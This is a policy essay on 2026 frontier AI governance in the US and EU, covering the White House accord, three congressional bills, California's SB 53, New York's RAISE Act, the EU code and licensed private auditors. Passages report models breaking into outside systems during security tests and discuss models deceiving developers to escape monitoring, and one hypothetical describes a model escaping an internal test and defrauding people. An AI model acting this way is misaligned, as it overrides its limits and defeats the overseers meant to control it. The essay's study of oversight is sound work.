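The voluntary program barely existed in the first week of August, when the Office of the National Cyber Director was due to show companies a draft. SiliconANGLE reported that the White House had published no specifics about how developers would submit models or how the government would test them. The program was voluntary on paper, but "voluntary" is a poor description of how Fable and GPT-5.6 reached the public. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, similarly describes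 a Senate bill that would require federal approval before any release as "in effect formalizing" what the administration already does.

This is poorly suited to encouraging cooperation, though it could be called a backstop power because the state did step in with something stricter. In Scholz's repeated game, a company complies because it can see what brings punishment and what ends it. Anthropic had broken no promise. It had held back Mythos on its own initiative, and the government then restricted the public version because of its capabilities. Other developers could conclude that a model that hacks well risks being restricted, but because the benchmarks were secret, they could not know what level of ability would lead to restrictions.

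Developers might also conclude that it is safer to disclose less. A developer that lets the NSA test a model early may be giving the government evidence for an export ban. If developers reason this way, the restrictions will keep the government from getting some of the information that the voluntary program was supposed to provide.

Officials may still have been right about Fable. If it could have done serious damage in the first weeks after release, a delay was probably worth the lost goodwill, and no federal law on frontier AI gave them a more orderly way to get one.

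### The accord of September 29

By September, concern had shifted from what criminals might do with AI models to what the models did unprompted. Anthropic disclosed in July that some of its models had broken into three outside organizations' systems during security tests in which the company had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet. An OpenAI incident had also affected Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On September 29, Trump hosted technology executives for lunch at the White House, and six companies signed a safety agreement.

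The agreement goes by two names. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, and some other commentators call it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The text that Trump posted on Truth Social is titled "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", according to Stan (2026) in *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign*. The second title is best treated as official because it comes from the president's own post and matches the name of the task force now following up the accord, the Super Intelligence Force.

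Each company that signed made four commitments:

- Controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that stop them from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team with enough authority to oversee this.
- An independent outside audit.
- A committee of independent board members to review the company's progress.

The six signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia, and xAI, which some accounts list under its parent company, SpaceX. No foreign developer signed, and neither did Microsoft or Amazon, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch. Microsoft's absence is a little surprising, since it lets CAISI test its models.

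The accord sets no penalties and at first had no timetable. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with harmful uses of AI. Duball noticed that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which normally pursues companies for breaking promises to consumers.

The first draft apparently came from Meta. Stan relays reports by Semafor and Politico that Mark Zuckerberg, the company's head, had the idea after talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson, who sat next to him at a state dinner for Xi Jinping the week before. Zuckerberg discussed principles with Nvidia's Jensen Huang and sent a draft to the other executives before the lunch, and Huang gathered support. Politico's account came from five people familiar with the meeting, two of whom said that Huang and administration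 officials helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment to Politico.

A company wrote the first draft, which is common under co-regulation and doesn't suggest bad intent. Under Braithwaite's scheme, an agency would then have had to approve the draft. Here, the government's only contributions were some help with the wording and the president's signature.

### The dates agreed on December 3

The accord gained a timetable two months later, when the companies met the Super Intelligence Force, which is chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The White House published the dates on social media that evening, and *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

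Each of the six companies is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for its technical controls by December 31, 2026. Each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and will "aim to hold" a meeting of its independent board committee by the same date.

These dates are useful because anyone can check whether a company has met the first three, such as having an auditor by January 1. But hiring an auditor is easier than completing an audit, and no deadline requires the auditor to finish. A company could sign a contract on December 30, agree on a scope in the spring, and receive the report after releasing two more models, without missing a deadline.

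The schedule is also awkward because the auditor arrives a month before the standards. The standards are internal, so the company largely decides what the auditor will measure it against. Unlike the nuclear industry's inspectors, the auditor has no duty under the accord to make sure the government hears about violations. The task force cannot fine a company for missing a deadline. It can complain, and the administration it belongs to has shown that it can take harsher action, but nobody has said which lapse would bring which response.

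### Is the accord worth having?

The best argument for the voluntary agreement is its speed. It went from a dinner conversation to six signatures in about a week, and the companies should have auditors three months after that. Congress has never moved that quickly on AI. Outside auditors who start now, even with a vague brief, may catch problems that a statute would address too late.

Supporters also value agreement across the industry. A developer that delays a release to run more tests loses ground to rivals that don't, and a joint promise reduces this disadvantage if everyone keeps it. Huang said the developers were "moving together as one". But a developer gains the most from skipping a test when all the others are being careful, and a promise alone doesn't remove that temptation. Published audits might, because rivals and customers could then see who had broken the promise. This is one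 reason the missing completion date matters so much.

Some hope the accord will lead to law. "This is a start," Zuckerberg told reporters, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering giving the commitments legal force. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path toward a self-regulation standard and in many ways a positive step, but found that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

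Critics, by contrast, expect a voluntary scheme to take the place of a law, as one did for coal ash. There was some reason to fear this. Duball described the accord as a stopgap and reported that Trump still opposed federal legislation, and Johnson said events had "rendered obsolete" the ideas in an earlier House report on AI. So far, though, the accord has not stopped members of Congress from writing bills. The three most serious ones all appeared or got stronger in the ten weeks after the accord.

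The more basic complaint is that companies are again judging themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Two weeks before the lunch, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Institute for Family Studies and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) had written to Senate leaders. Their letter called recent voluntary commitments a step forward but said they would reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". It asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and continued freedom for states to go further.

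Trump responded to such demands by saying the models are too complex for outsiders: "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models." The information gap is a real difficulty, but his argument is a strange defense of an accord whose third commitment is to bring in outsiders to examine the models.

The coalition has the stronger argument on the main point. Under the accord, the companies write the standards and choose the auditors who check compliance, and no one is responsible for punishing violations. This is self-regulation, even though the president signed the accord. It could still do some good, but it looks more like the chemical industry's Responsible Care program than the nuclear operators' inspections, which had a regulator behind them.

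### Three bills that would make the duties binding

Three proposals in Congress would supply the missing law. Before the accord, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, had praised one of the main ideas, placing independent monitors inside AI companies, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). He added that only legislation could require this of all the companies. His MONITOR Act followed on December 3.

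Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act in July. According to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*, that version sorted developers into three tiers by size. Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations would have had to publish transparency reports and report incidents. A developer with $50 million in revenue that had spent $1 billion on AI development over three years would have had to register, publish a safety framework, and undergo an annual independent audit. A third tier covered the very largest companies. The bill would also have given the government an emergency power and overridden some state laws. Trahan's revised version would no longer override stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

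The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. When the three released an outline on November 19, Jacobs said, "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The outline includes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

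Hashim and colleagues compared the three. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ over who does the testing and what a developer has to show:

| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
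| What a model must satisfy | No binding federal safety standard | Federal approval before release | Safety standards that the government sets |
| Who can block a model | The federal government, if the model is dangerous | The federal government, by refusing approval | The Commerce Secretary |

Under FRONTIER, Tarn would decide when a model was ready. Private checkers would review its work, and the government would step in only if it saw a danger. MONITOR would make Tarn wait for permission. This would turn the improvised approvals of summer 2026 into a statutory licensing system, so Tarn would at least know whom to ask. SAFE AI goes furthest. Government staff would test the model before Tarn's employees could use it, which matters because several of the 2026 break-ins involved models that companies were still testing. Tarn would also be liable for unintended actions its models took against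 other people.

SAFE AI would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models improve, or how much computing power and other input goes into building them, and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues interpret these powers as enough to ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their own successors. CAISI is small for such a large responsibility, and SAFE AI depends more than competing proposals on the government acquiring expertise it now lacks. FRONTIER and MONITOR depend on private checkers being skilled and independent.

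None of the three will start soon. Any bill not passed before the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce theirs. Democrats will control the new Congress, but overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. Under SAFE AI, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If Trump signed the bill in January 2027, government evaluators would probably not be working inside the companies until the middle of 2028.

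## Laws that bind companies to safety rules they write themselves

Congress has yet to pass a law on frontier AI, but California and the European Union already have one, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027. All three use the safety framework, a document in which a developer says how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Developers first wrote these frameworks voluntarily. Twenty companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and CSIS counts those commitments among the lightest of the nine sets of rules it compared. The two state laws require large developers to have a framework and penalize them for breaking it. This is close to the enforced self-regulation that Braithwaite proposed in 1982, except that no agency has to approve what the company writes.

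### What Braithwaite hoped to gain

Braithwaite's main example was company accounts. Most countries required accounts to be "true and fair" or to follow accepted standards. Prosecutors struggled to win cases, because a defendant could easily find an eminent accountant who thought its methods acceptable. Legislatures could have written detailed rules instead, but no single set would suit both a bank and a manufacturer. If each company wrote its own detailed rules and an agency ratified them, the rules would fit the business and a breach would be easier to prove.

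Braithwaite also expected such rules to change faster. When researchers discover that an industrial chemical causes cancer, an agency that writes one rule for every industry can spend years answering objections. Under enforced self-regulation, it would tell every company to write a stricter rule immediately. Companies with strong enough drafts would already be following them while the agency argued with the rest. This speed is probably the best reason to try the method on frontier AI.

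Employees might also know the rules better, because the company wouldn't have to teach them a government rulebook as well as its own. They might take the rules more seriously too, because managers can't so easily dismiss a rule as stupid if they wrote it. Braithwaite's research drew on interviews with more than 200 executives, some of whom treated safety as the government's job. One Australian drug executive said that if the company fudged a research result, it was up to the health department to find out.

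American coal mines offer some evidence on whether companies follow safety rules they write themselves. A mining company could ask the Mine Safety and Health Administration to replace a standard rule with its own if it protected miners equally well, and the agency had granted about 600 such requests since 1977. Officials said they rarely had to cite a company for breaking a rule it had requested. They credited the companies' commitment, but companies may have requested rules they could easily keep. Violations could still be prosecuted. After a roof fall killed a miner, a mine official at the Vanhoose Coal Company was sentenced to 60 days in prison for departing from the approved roof-support plan.

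The scheme's weakness is that companies have a strong incentive to write lenient rules. Braithwaite admitted he had no satisfactory answer to this, since company lawyers would study a draft more closely than any official and could insert provisions whose effect the agency missed. The main protection was that the agency would reject any rules that fell below minimum standards in legislation. Braithwaite also wanted some limits that companies could not set for themselves. He argued that the maximum level of coal dust should be national and non-negotiable, and that a mine that couldn't meet it should close.

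One program Braithwaite found did not require prior approval. Companies that stored oil had to write a plan for preventing spills and could be fined for departing from it, but the Environmental Protection Agency read the plan only if a spill occurred. A professional engineer still had to certify the plan first. California's law resembles this program but does not require such certification.

### California's SB 53

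The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. According to the National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026), these duties took effect on January 1, 2026.

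A large developer must write a framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework has to describe how the developer approaches ten topics:

- drawing on national, international and industry standards
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing whether a model has reached them
- applying safeguards in response to the results
- reviewing tests and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
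- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
- updating the framework
- protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model
- identifying and responding to safety incidents
- making sure that the company carries all this out
- managing risks from its own internal use of models, including a model that gets around oversight

Developers must address the subjects on the list, but they decide what to do about each one. For example, a developer must describe its approach to outside testing, but the law doesn't require it to use any. An earlier draft did require outside testing, as CSIS notes, but the legislature removed the requirement before passing the bill.

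Every frontier developer must also publish a short report when it releases a new model, covering matters such as intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. If a large developer assesses the risks of using its models internally, it must send a summary to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

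A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The California Legislature defined these incidents narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. A model's deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A model's breaking into another company's computers, as some of Anthropic's did during security tests, would probably not have to be reported unless it injured someone or did enormous damage.

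The law also forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

A clause in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* turns the framework into enforced self-regulation. A large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" is liable to a civil penalty, which only the state attorney general can seek. The section also covers missing documents, unreported incidents and misleading statements, but it applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law without risking this penalty.

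The attorney general will often need an insider to reveal a breach, because developers can redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish. SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a violation or a serious danger, and it requires large developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. These employees partly fill the role of Braithwaite's compliance director, but they have no duty to report, as the director did.

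A developer can also rewrite its framework, and no official can reject the new version. After a material change, the developer has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. If the 30 days start when the developer makes the change, it could weaken a rule, release a model under the weaker rule, and publish the justification weeks later. But a court might decide that the published version binds the developer until it posts a new one.

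### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is not yet in force. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 and the final one in March 2026. The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies most of SB 53, including the size thresholds and the penalty for breaking one's own framework. But it requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the ten topics, whereas SB 53 requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" them. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred.

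New York's RAISE Act also creates a specialized regulator, an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write regulations and may add reporting requirements, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the office, renew it every two years, and share the office's costs. The act does not expressly let the office approve or reject a framework.

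The office made its first full-time hire in September, as Spangler reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). By mid-November, the office had opened registration for developers, and the attorney general had announced a separate unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

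### The European Union's duties and code

The EU's AI Act imposes duties that apply regardless of a company's own safety rules. Since August 2, 2025, providers of new general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, give information about the model to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source providers are exempt from some of these duties.

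The Act places heavier duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such a risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the European Commission can designate smaller models. Providers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay and keep the models secure.

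A code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives the details. Independent experts drafted it with comments from about a thousand participants, including the developers. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which covers only models with systemic risk. A company that signs this chapter agrees to write a framework that defines measurable levels of risk in terms of what a model can do, and to justify the level it accepts. It must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The company sends the framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Outside evaluators must normally test the model too, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find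 a qualified evaluator.

Signing the code is voluntary. Signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act until formal European standards are ready. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties but must convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The Commission also considers a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine. By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole code, and xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta had refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

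The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order a provider to reduce a risk, restrict or withdraw a model from the European market, and impose fines. It can use these powers against Meta as well as OpenAI because it enforces the Act, not the code. For the same reason, a European provider that departs from its own framework does not automatically break the law, although the lapse may help show that it failed in its duties.

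| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2026 |
| Computing threshold for the safety duties | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations, or designation |
| What the framework must contain | The developer's approach to ten topics | A detailed account of the same topics | For signatories, measurable risk levels and a justification |
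| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | For signatories, 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Is breaking one's own framework a violation? | Yes | Yes | Not by itself |

### The same incident under two frameworks

Suppose that Tarn, the invented developer, promises in its framework that outside biologists will test the final version of every model for ten working days. A rival, Brack, says in its own that it "seeks external expertise where appropriate" and applies "proportionate" safeguards. Both release a model in a hurry. Tarn's engineers make late changes, so the biologists get only six days with the final version and find nothing wrong. Brack doesn't show its model to any outside biologists.

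Some months later, each model gives a user expert help in releasing a toxin, and each release makes 60 people seriously ill. Both companies report their incidents on time and tell the truth about their testing.

Tarn has broken the law in California because it did not comply with its own framework. It could argue that six days were enough, but a similar argument failed for Chrysler in a 1979 case that Braithwaite describes. Chrysler had departed from the specifications in its application for an emissions certificate, and the court upheld the penalties even though Chrysler claimed that its cars still met the federal limits. The case concerned a different statute, so it is only a guide to how a court might treat Tarn.

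Brack has probably not broken SB 53. Causing an incident is not in itself a violation, and Brack did the little that its framework required. The attorney general could argue that the framework was too empty to describe any approach, or that the word "proportionate" was misleading, but either would be harder to prove than Tarn's four-day shortfall. Tarn is therefore more likely to have broken the law, even though it took more care. Victims might sue either company under ordinary liability law, which SB 53 leaves in place, but Tarn's broken promise could also help them in a suit against Tarn.

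Brack would find it harder to comply with the laws in New York and Europe. New York's attorney general could point out that "where appropriate" is not a detailed description. In Europe, Brack would have to show that it had properly tested for and reduced the risk, regardless of what it had written in its framework.

Lawyers who advise a developer in California will see that each added promise raises the risk of a breach. Suppose a company has a 5% chance each year of breaking any specific promise, through accident or haste, and that these breaches are independent. Its chance of at least one breach in a year is about 23% with five promises (1 − 0.95⁵) and about 87% with 40. The longer framework may make the company's models much safer and still increase its legal exposure. The company can easily reduce that exposure by deleting promises or adding "where appropriate" to them.

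But a detailed framework can also help a company reassure business customers and recruit safety researchers. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for companies of this size, so they may worry more about bad publicity and private lawsuits. Raising the penalty would not solve the problem by itself, because a larger fine for breaking promises would also give companies more reason to avoid making them.

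Braithwaite considered easier convictions an advantage of specific rules. That advantage depends on someone other than the company requiring the rules to be specific, and SB 53 does not assign anyone to do this.

### How to keep the promises from shrinking

One remedy is to require more detail by law. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes that each framework explain how the developer tests for each danger and why those tests are sufficient, define its thresholds by model behavior or test results, and specify when the developer will notify federal authorities. Brack's framework would meet none of these requirements. But Brack could write a detailed framework with thresholds so high that no model would ever reach them.

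A law can deal with that by setting a minimum level of safety as well as a minimum level of detail. The New York State Senate's *S. 10456* (2026), a bill Senator Gounardes introduced in May, would order the state's new office to set standards that frameworks must meet by July 1, 2028. The standards would have to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk", and the office would review them every year. The office would also decide what level is unreasonable. A broader proposal, known as RAISE Act 2.0, would give regulators more authority to scrutinize how companies develop models and could limit their computing resources, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

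Braithwaite's remedy was to have a regulator approve the rules. Most coal mine plans for roofs, dust and ventilation took an official only a couple of days to review, though an unusual one could take 30. Frontier AI has so few developers that a regulator could spend months on each framework. Finding people able to judge the frameworks would be harder. Mining officials could use written criteria for seven established kinds of roof support, but AI safeguards have no equivalent. A weak review could do harm, because after an accident the company could say that the state had accepted its plan.

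Approval would also slow changes, and speed was one of the reasons for letting companies write the rules. A regulator could reduce the delay by letting developers strengthen a framework immediately and requiring permission only to weaken it.

Braithwaite also suggested punishing a company more severely for having no rules than for breaking them. SB 53 has the same maximum penalty for both. A higher maximum for missing or evasive frameworks would remove some of Brack's advantage over Tarn.

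### A federal floor

ARI would put minimum standards into federal law. Its plan covers developers that have trained or started training a model using at least 10²⁶ operations and that spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A federal regulator would consult developers, government testers and independent researchers, then set the standards itself and revise them on a fixed cycle. Revisions could change the technical requirements but would have to keep the public at least as safe as before. ARI wants this rule because developers can now loosen their own commitments whenever they like.

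Federal examiners would check separately whether a developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. Tarn would fail the first check and Brack the second. This is fairer than the result under California's law, where only Tarn faces much legal risk.

A minimum standard that can only rise creates a new incentive problem, however. ARI says that a developer with stronger safeguards could prompt the regulator to demand more from everyone in the next cycle. A company that invents an expensive safeguard might therefore keep quiet about it, unless it expects the new rule to cost its rivals even more.

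Braithwaite cites work by the economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser showing that tightening a standard beyond some point can worsen an industry's overall performance, because more companies decide to risk the penalty. ARI's plan reduces this danger by having examiners check developers continually. In an emergency, the government could halt a model for 72 hours, or longer if it went to court.

A developer that met the federal standards would satisfy any equivalent or weaker state requirement, but stricter state rules would still apply. By contrast, CSIS describes the White House's legislative recommendations of March 2026 as a light national framework that would preempt existing and future state AI laws. Developers would then have a single set of rules to follow, but if those rules only required them to publish their own frameworks, no state could correct Brack's.

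Among the bills in Congress, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to ARI's approach because the government would set the standards. The revised FRONTIER Act would rely more on independent verification organizations to expose a weak framework. ARI thinks no healthy market for such organizations exists yet. It would have the government do all the checking at first and let accredited private bodies take over some compliance work later. The government would always judge whether a framework is good enough.

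## Licensed private auditors

A healthy market for AI auditors is unlikely to grow while developers can go without them. Two proposals would use the law to create that market. Under both, the government licenses several private bodies to oversee developers, each developer picks one and pays it, and the government can revoke a license. Recent state laws call such a body an independent verification organization (IVO).

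### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, developed the idea of a regulatory market, in which the government decides what result it wants and leaves the method to others. For example, the government might want an AI model to make it no easier for terrorists to build a biological weapon than existing tools do, or self-driving cars to have a lower accident rate than human drivers.

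Licensed private regulators then work out what developers must do to achieve the result. Suppose Tarn, the invented developer, hires a private regulator called Quill. Quill designs an experiment in which novices attempt laboratory tasks with and without Tarn's model, sets the pass mark, and tells Tarn which safeguards to add. Tarn satisfies the government by satisfying Quill, and faces penalties if it hires no private regulator or ignores Quill's requirements. The government concentrates on overseeing Quill, and can suspend or revoke its license if its methods don't produce the required result.

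FINRA oversees American brokers in a similar way but has no competitors. Hadfield wants several private regulators in each field, partly because competition would reward those that found better and cheaper ways to test models. Investors might fund that research on a larger scale than a government would. Competition also makes the threat to revoke a regulator's license believable, because the developers it oversees could move to another regulator. The law would have to make switching easy, for instance by letting developers take their data with them.

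Private regulators could be corrupt or too friendly to their clients. Hadfield replies that public regulators face similar temptations, such as campaign money and the prospect of a job in the industry, while a private regulator that gives in can lose its whole business at once. But Hadfield concedes that the integrity of this approach "rests entirely on the capacity of government" to regulate the private regulators.

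That capacity depends on measuring results. Self-driving cars have enough accidents to measure, but AI catastrophes are too rare for that. Suppose Quill is so lax that each of its six clients has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. The chance that none of them causes one in five years is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. The government would probably see a perfect record and renew Quill's license. To catch Quill before a catastrophe, officials would have to judge its methods, which takes some of the expertise that the scheme was supposed to spare them. They would need less of it than if they regulated every developer directly, and they could demand any records from Quill as a condition of its license.

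### Private governance

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) borrows much from Hadfield and Clark but makes participation voluntary. Dean Ball wrote it while he was a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification organizations (IVOs). Under the plan, a government commission licenses private bodies, which write safety standards and audit each participating developer once a year. A developer that passes gets a safe harbor from tort suits seeking compensation for harm that other people cause by misusing its models.

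| | Hadfield's regulatory markets | Ball's private governance |
|---|---|---|
| Must developers take part? | Yes | No |
| Who decides what level of safety is enough? | Government sets the outcome | Private bodies write the standard; lawmakers could add targets later |
| Why would a developer comply? | It faces penalties otherwise | It gains protection from some lawsuits |
| What happens to clients if their overseer loses its license? | They must find another | They all lose their legal protection |

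The most important difference between the two plans is who decides how much risk is acceptable. Hadfield's plan leaves that decision to the government. Ball's commission would check whether an applicant is technically competent and independent of industry, but would have no broad power to make rules. A private body could therefore decide how much risk the public bears, at least until lawmakers set targets.

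Ball defends the safe harbor by comparing AI to other basic technologies. If a swindler uses the telephone, the victims can't sue the telephone company. A general-purpose AI model has even more possible misuses, and Ball fears that a single jury verdict could set back the whole American industry. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate people, since victims receive roughly half of what tort defendants pay, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal vaccine injury program.

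Ball's plan, however, has no fund like the one that pays claimants in the vaccine program. If a criminal used a certified model to attack a hospital, the patients could sue the criminal, who might have no money. Ball suggests that lawmakers could limit the protection, for example by ending or weakening it when damage exceeds $500 million. A developer would also lose the safe harbor if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and would stay liable for harm from its own use of its models. If one of Tarn's models escaped during an internal test and defrauded people, the victims could still sue Tarn.

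Whether developers would join depends on how much they fear lawsuits. If a developer expects a 1% chance each year of a $2 billion judgment over misuse, the safe harbor is worth about $20 million a year to it, and it should join if certification costs less. A developer that expects courts to dismiss such suits anyway gains little.

To stop developers from choosing the most lenient overseer, Ball relies on the rule in the table's last row. If one client of a lax body causes a major harm and the commission revokes the body's license, its other clients lose their protection too. Careful developers would then have a reason to avoid lax bodies. Ball calls this a blunt instrument, and it may be too blunt to use because there are so few frontier developers. Revoking one license might expose half the industry to lawsuits at once, and a commission would hesitate to do that over anything short of a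 disaster.

### What has become law

No state has adopted either plan in full. Illinois requires audits but doesn't license the auditors. California will approve auditors but doesn't require anyone to hire them.

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, in July 2026. It largely follows California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and its main duties apply to developers of the same size. It goes further than either by requiring large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3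 million for later ones.

According to the law firm Cooley, the auditor judges whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, examines its internal controls, and lists any material departures from the law's requirements. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version, and give the report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The White House accord has no such reporting rule.

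Illinois requires its auditors to have appropriate expertise, avoid specified conflicts of interest and follow generally accepted auditing standards, but few such standards exist for frontier AI. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, objected that the law describes a profession that does not exist. The 18 months between the law's signing and the first audits give that profession some time to form.

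California's SB 813 might help build that profession. The state senate gave the bill final approval on August 30, 2026, by a vote of 37–0, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 9. By January 1, 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. Grounds for suspension include conflicts of interest, false statements in an audit report and cybersecurity lapses. Designated IVOs must report every year on their methods and funding.

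The bill became much weaker in the legislature. An earlier version, which Fathom backed, would have shielded a developer from tort suits if it met the standards of an accredited private body, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A jury can hear that Tarn passed an audit and still find Tarn liable. California therefore dropped the main reward Ball had proposed for hiring an auditor.

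A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors and prohibits unregistered ones from offering or conducting audits, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. California will know who the auditors are, but registration doesn't certify their quality, which IVO designation is meant to do.

Virginia has so far only ordered a study. Its bill as introduced would have let the state's information technology agency license IVOs, according to the Virginia Public Access Project's *SB384* (2026). The version that Governor Abigail Spanberger signed in April instead told a legislative commission to evaluate the idea and report by November 1, 2026. According to the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), the commission had to consider whether anyone can measure AI risk well enough for such a scheme,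 what it would cost, and, if the commission favored IVOs, which agency might license them. The Transparency Coalition expected lawmakers to take up a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study went as intended.

Connecticut has already enacted a law that includes a pilot program for independent verification organizations (IVOs), according to AI Frontiers. Under the law, enacted in the spring of 2026, the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs. Their certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it.

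The licensing plan first appeared in Congress in the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that circulated in June 2026. Its successor, the FRONTIER Act, would require the IVOs that audit the largest developers to get a license and report to federal overseers.

### Why lenient auditors might win

All these arrangements let the developer choose its auditor, or at least don't forbid it. AI Frontiers considers this the main flaw in the idea. The argument runs as follows:

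1. The developer picks the auditor and pays it.
2. Auditors compete for a small number of clients. Only six companies signed the White House accord, so losing one client could cost an auditor a sixth of its potential market.
3. A developer prefers an auditor that asks for less and is likely to pass it.
4. Strict auditors therefore lose business until they relax or close, and a passing grade stops meaning much.

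California's law is meant to interrupt this sequence. An IVO may charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, but the fee can't depend on the result. Tarn therefore can't offer its auditor a bonus for a pass, but the auditor can still hope for Tarn's business next year, which is worth more to it than any bonus.

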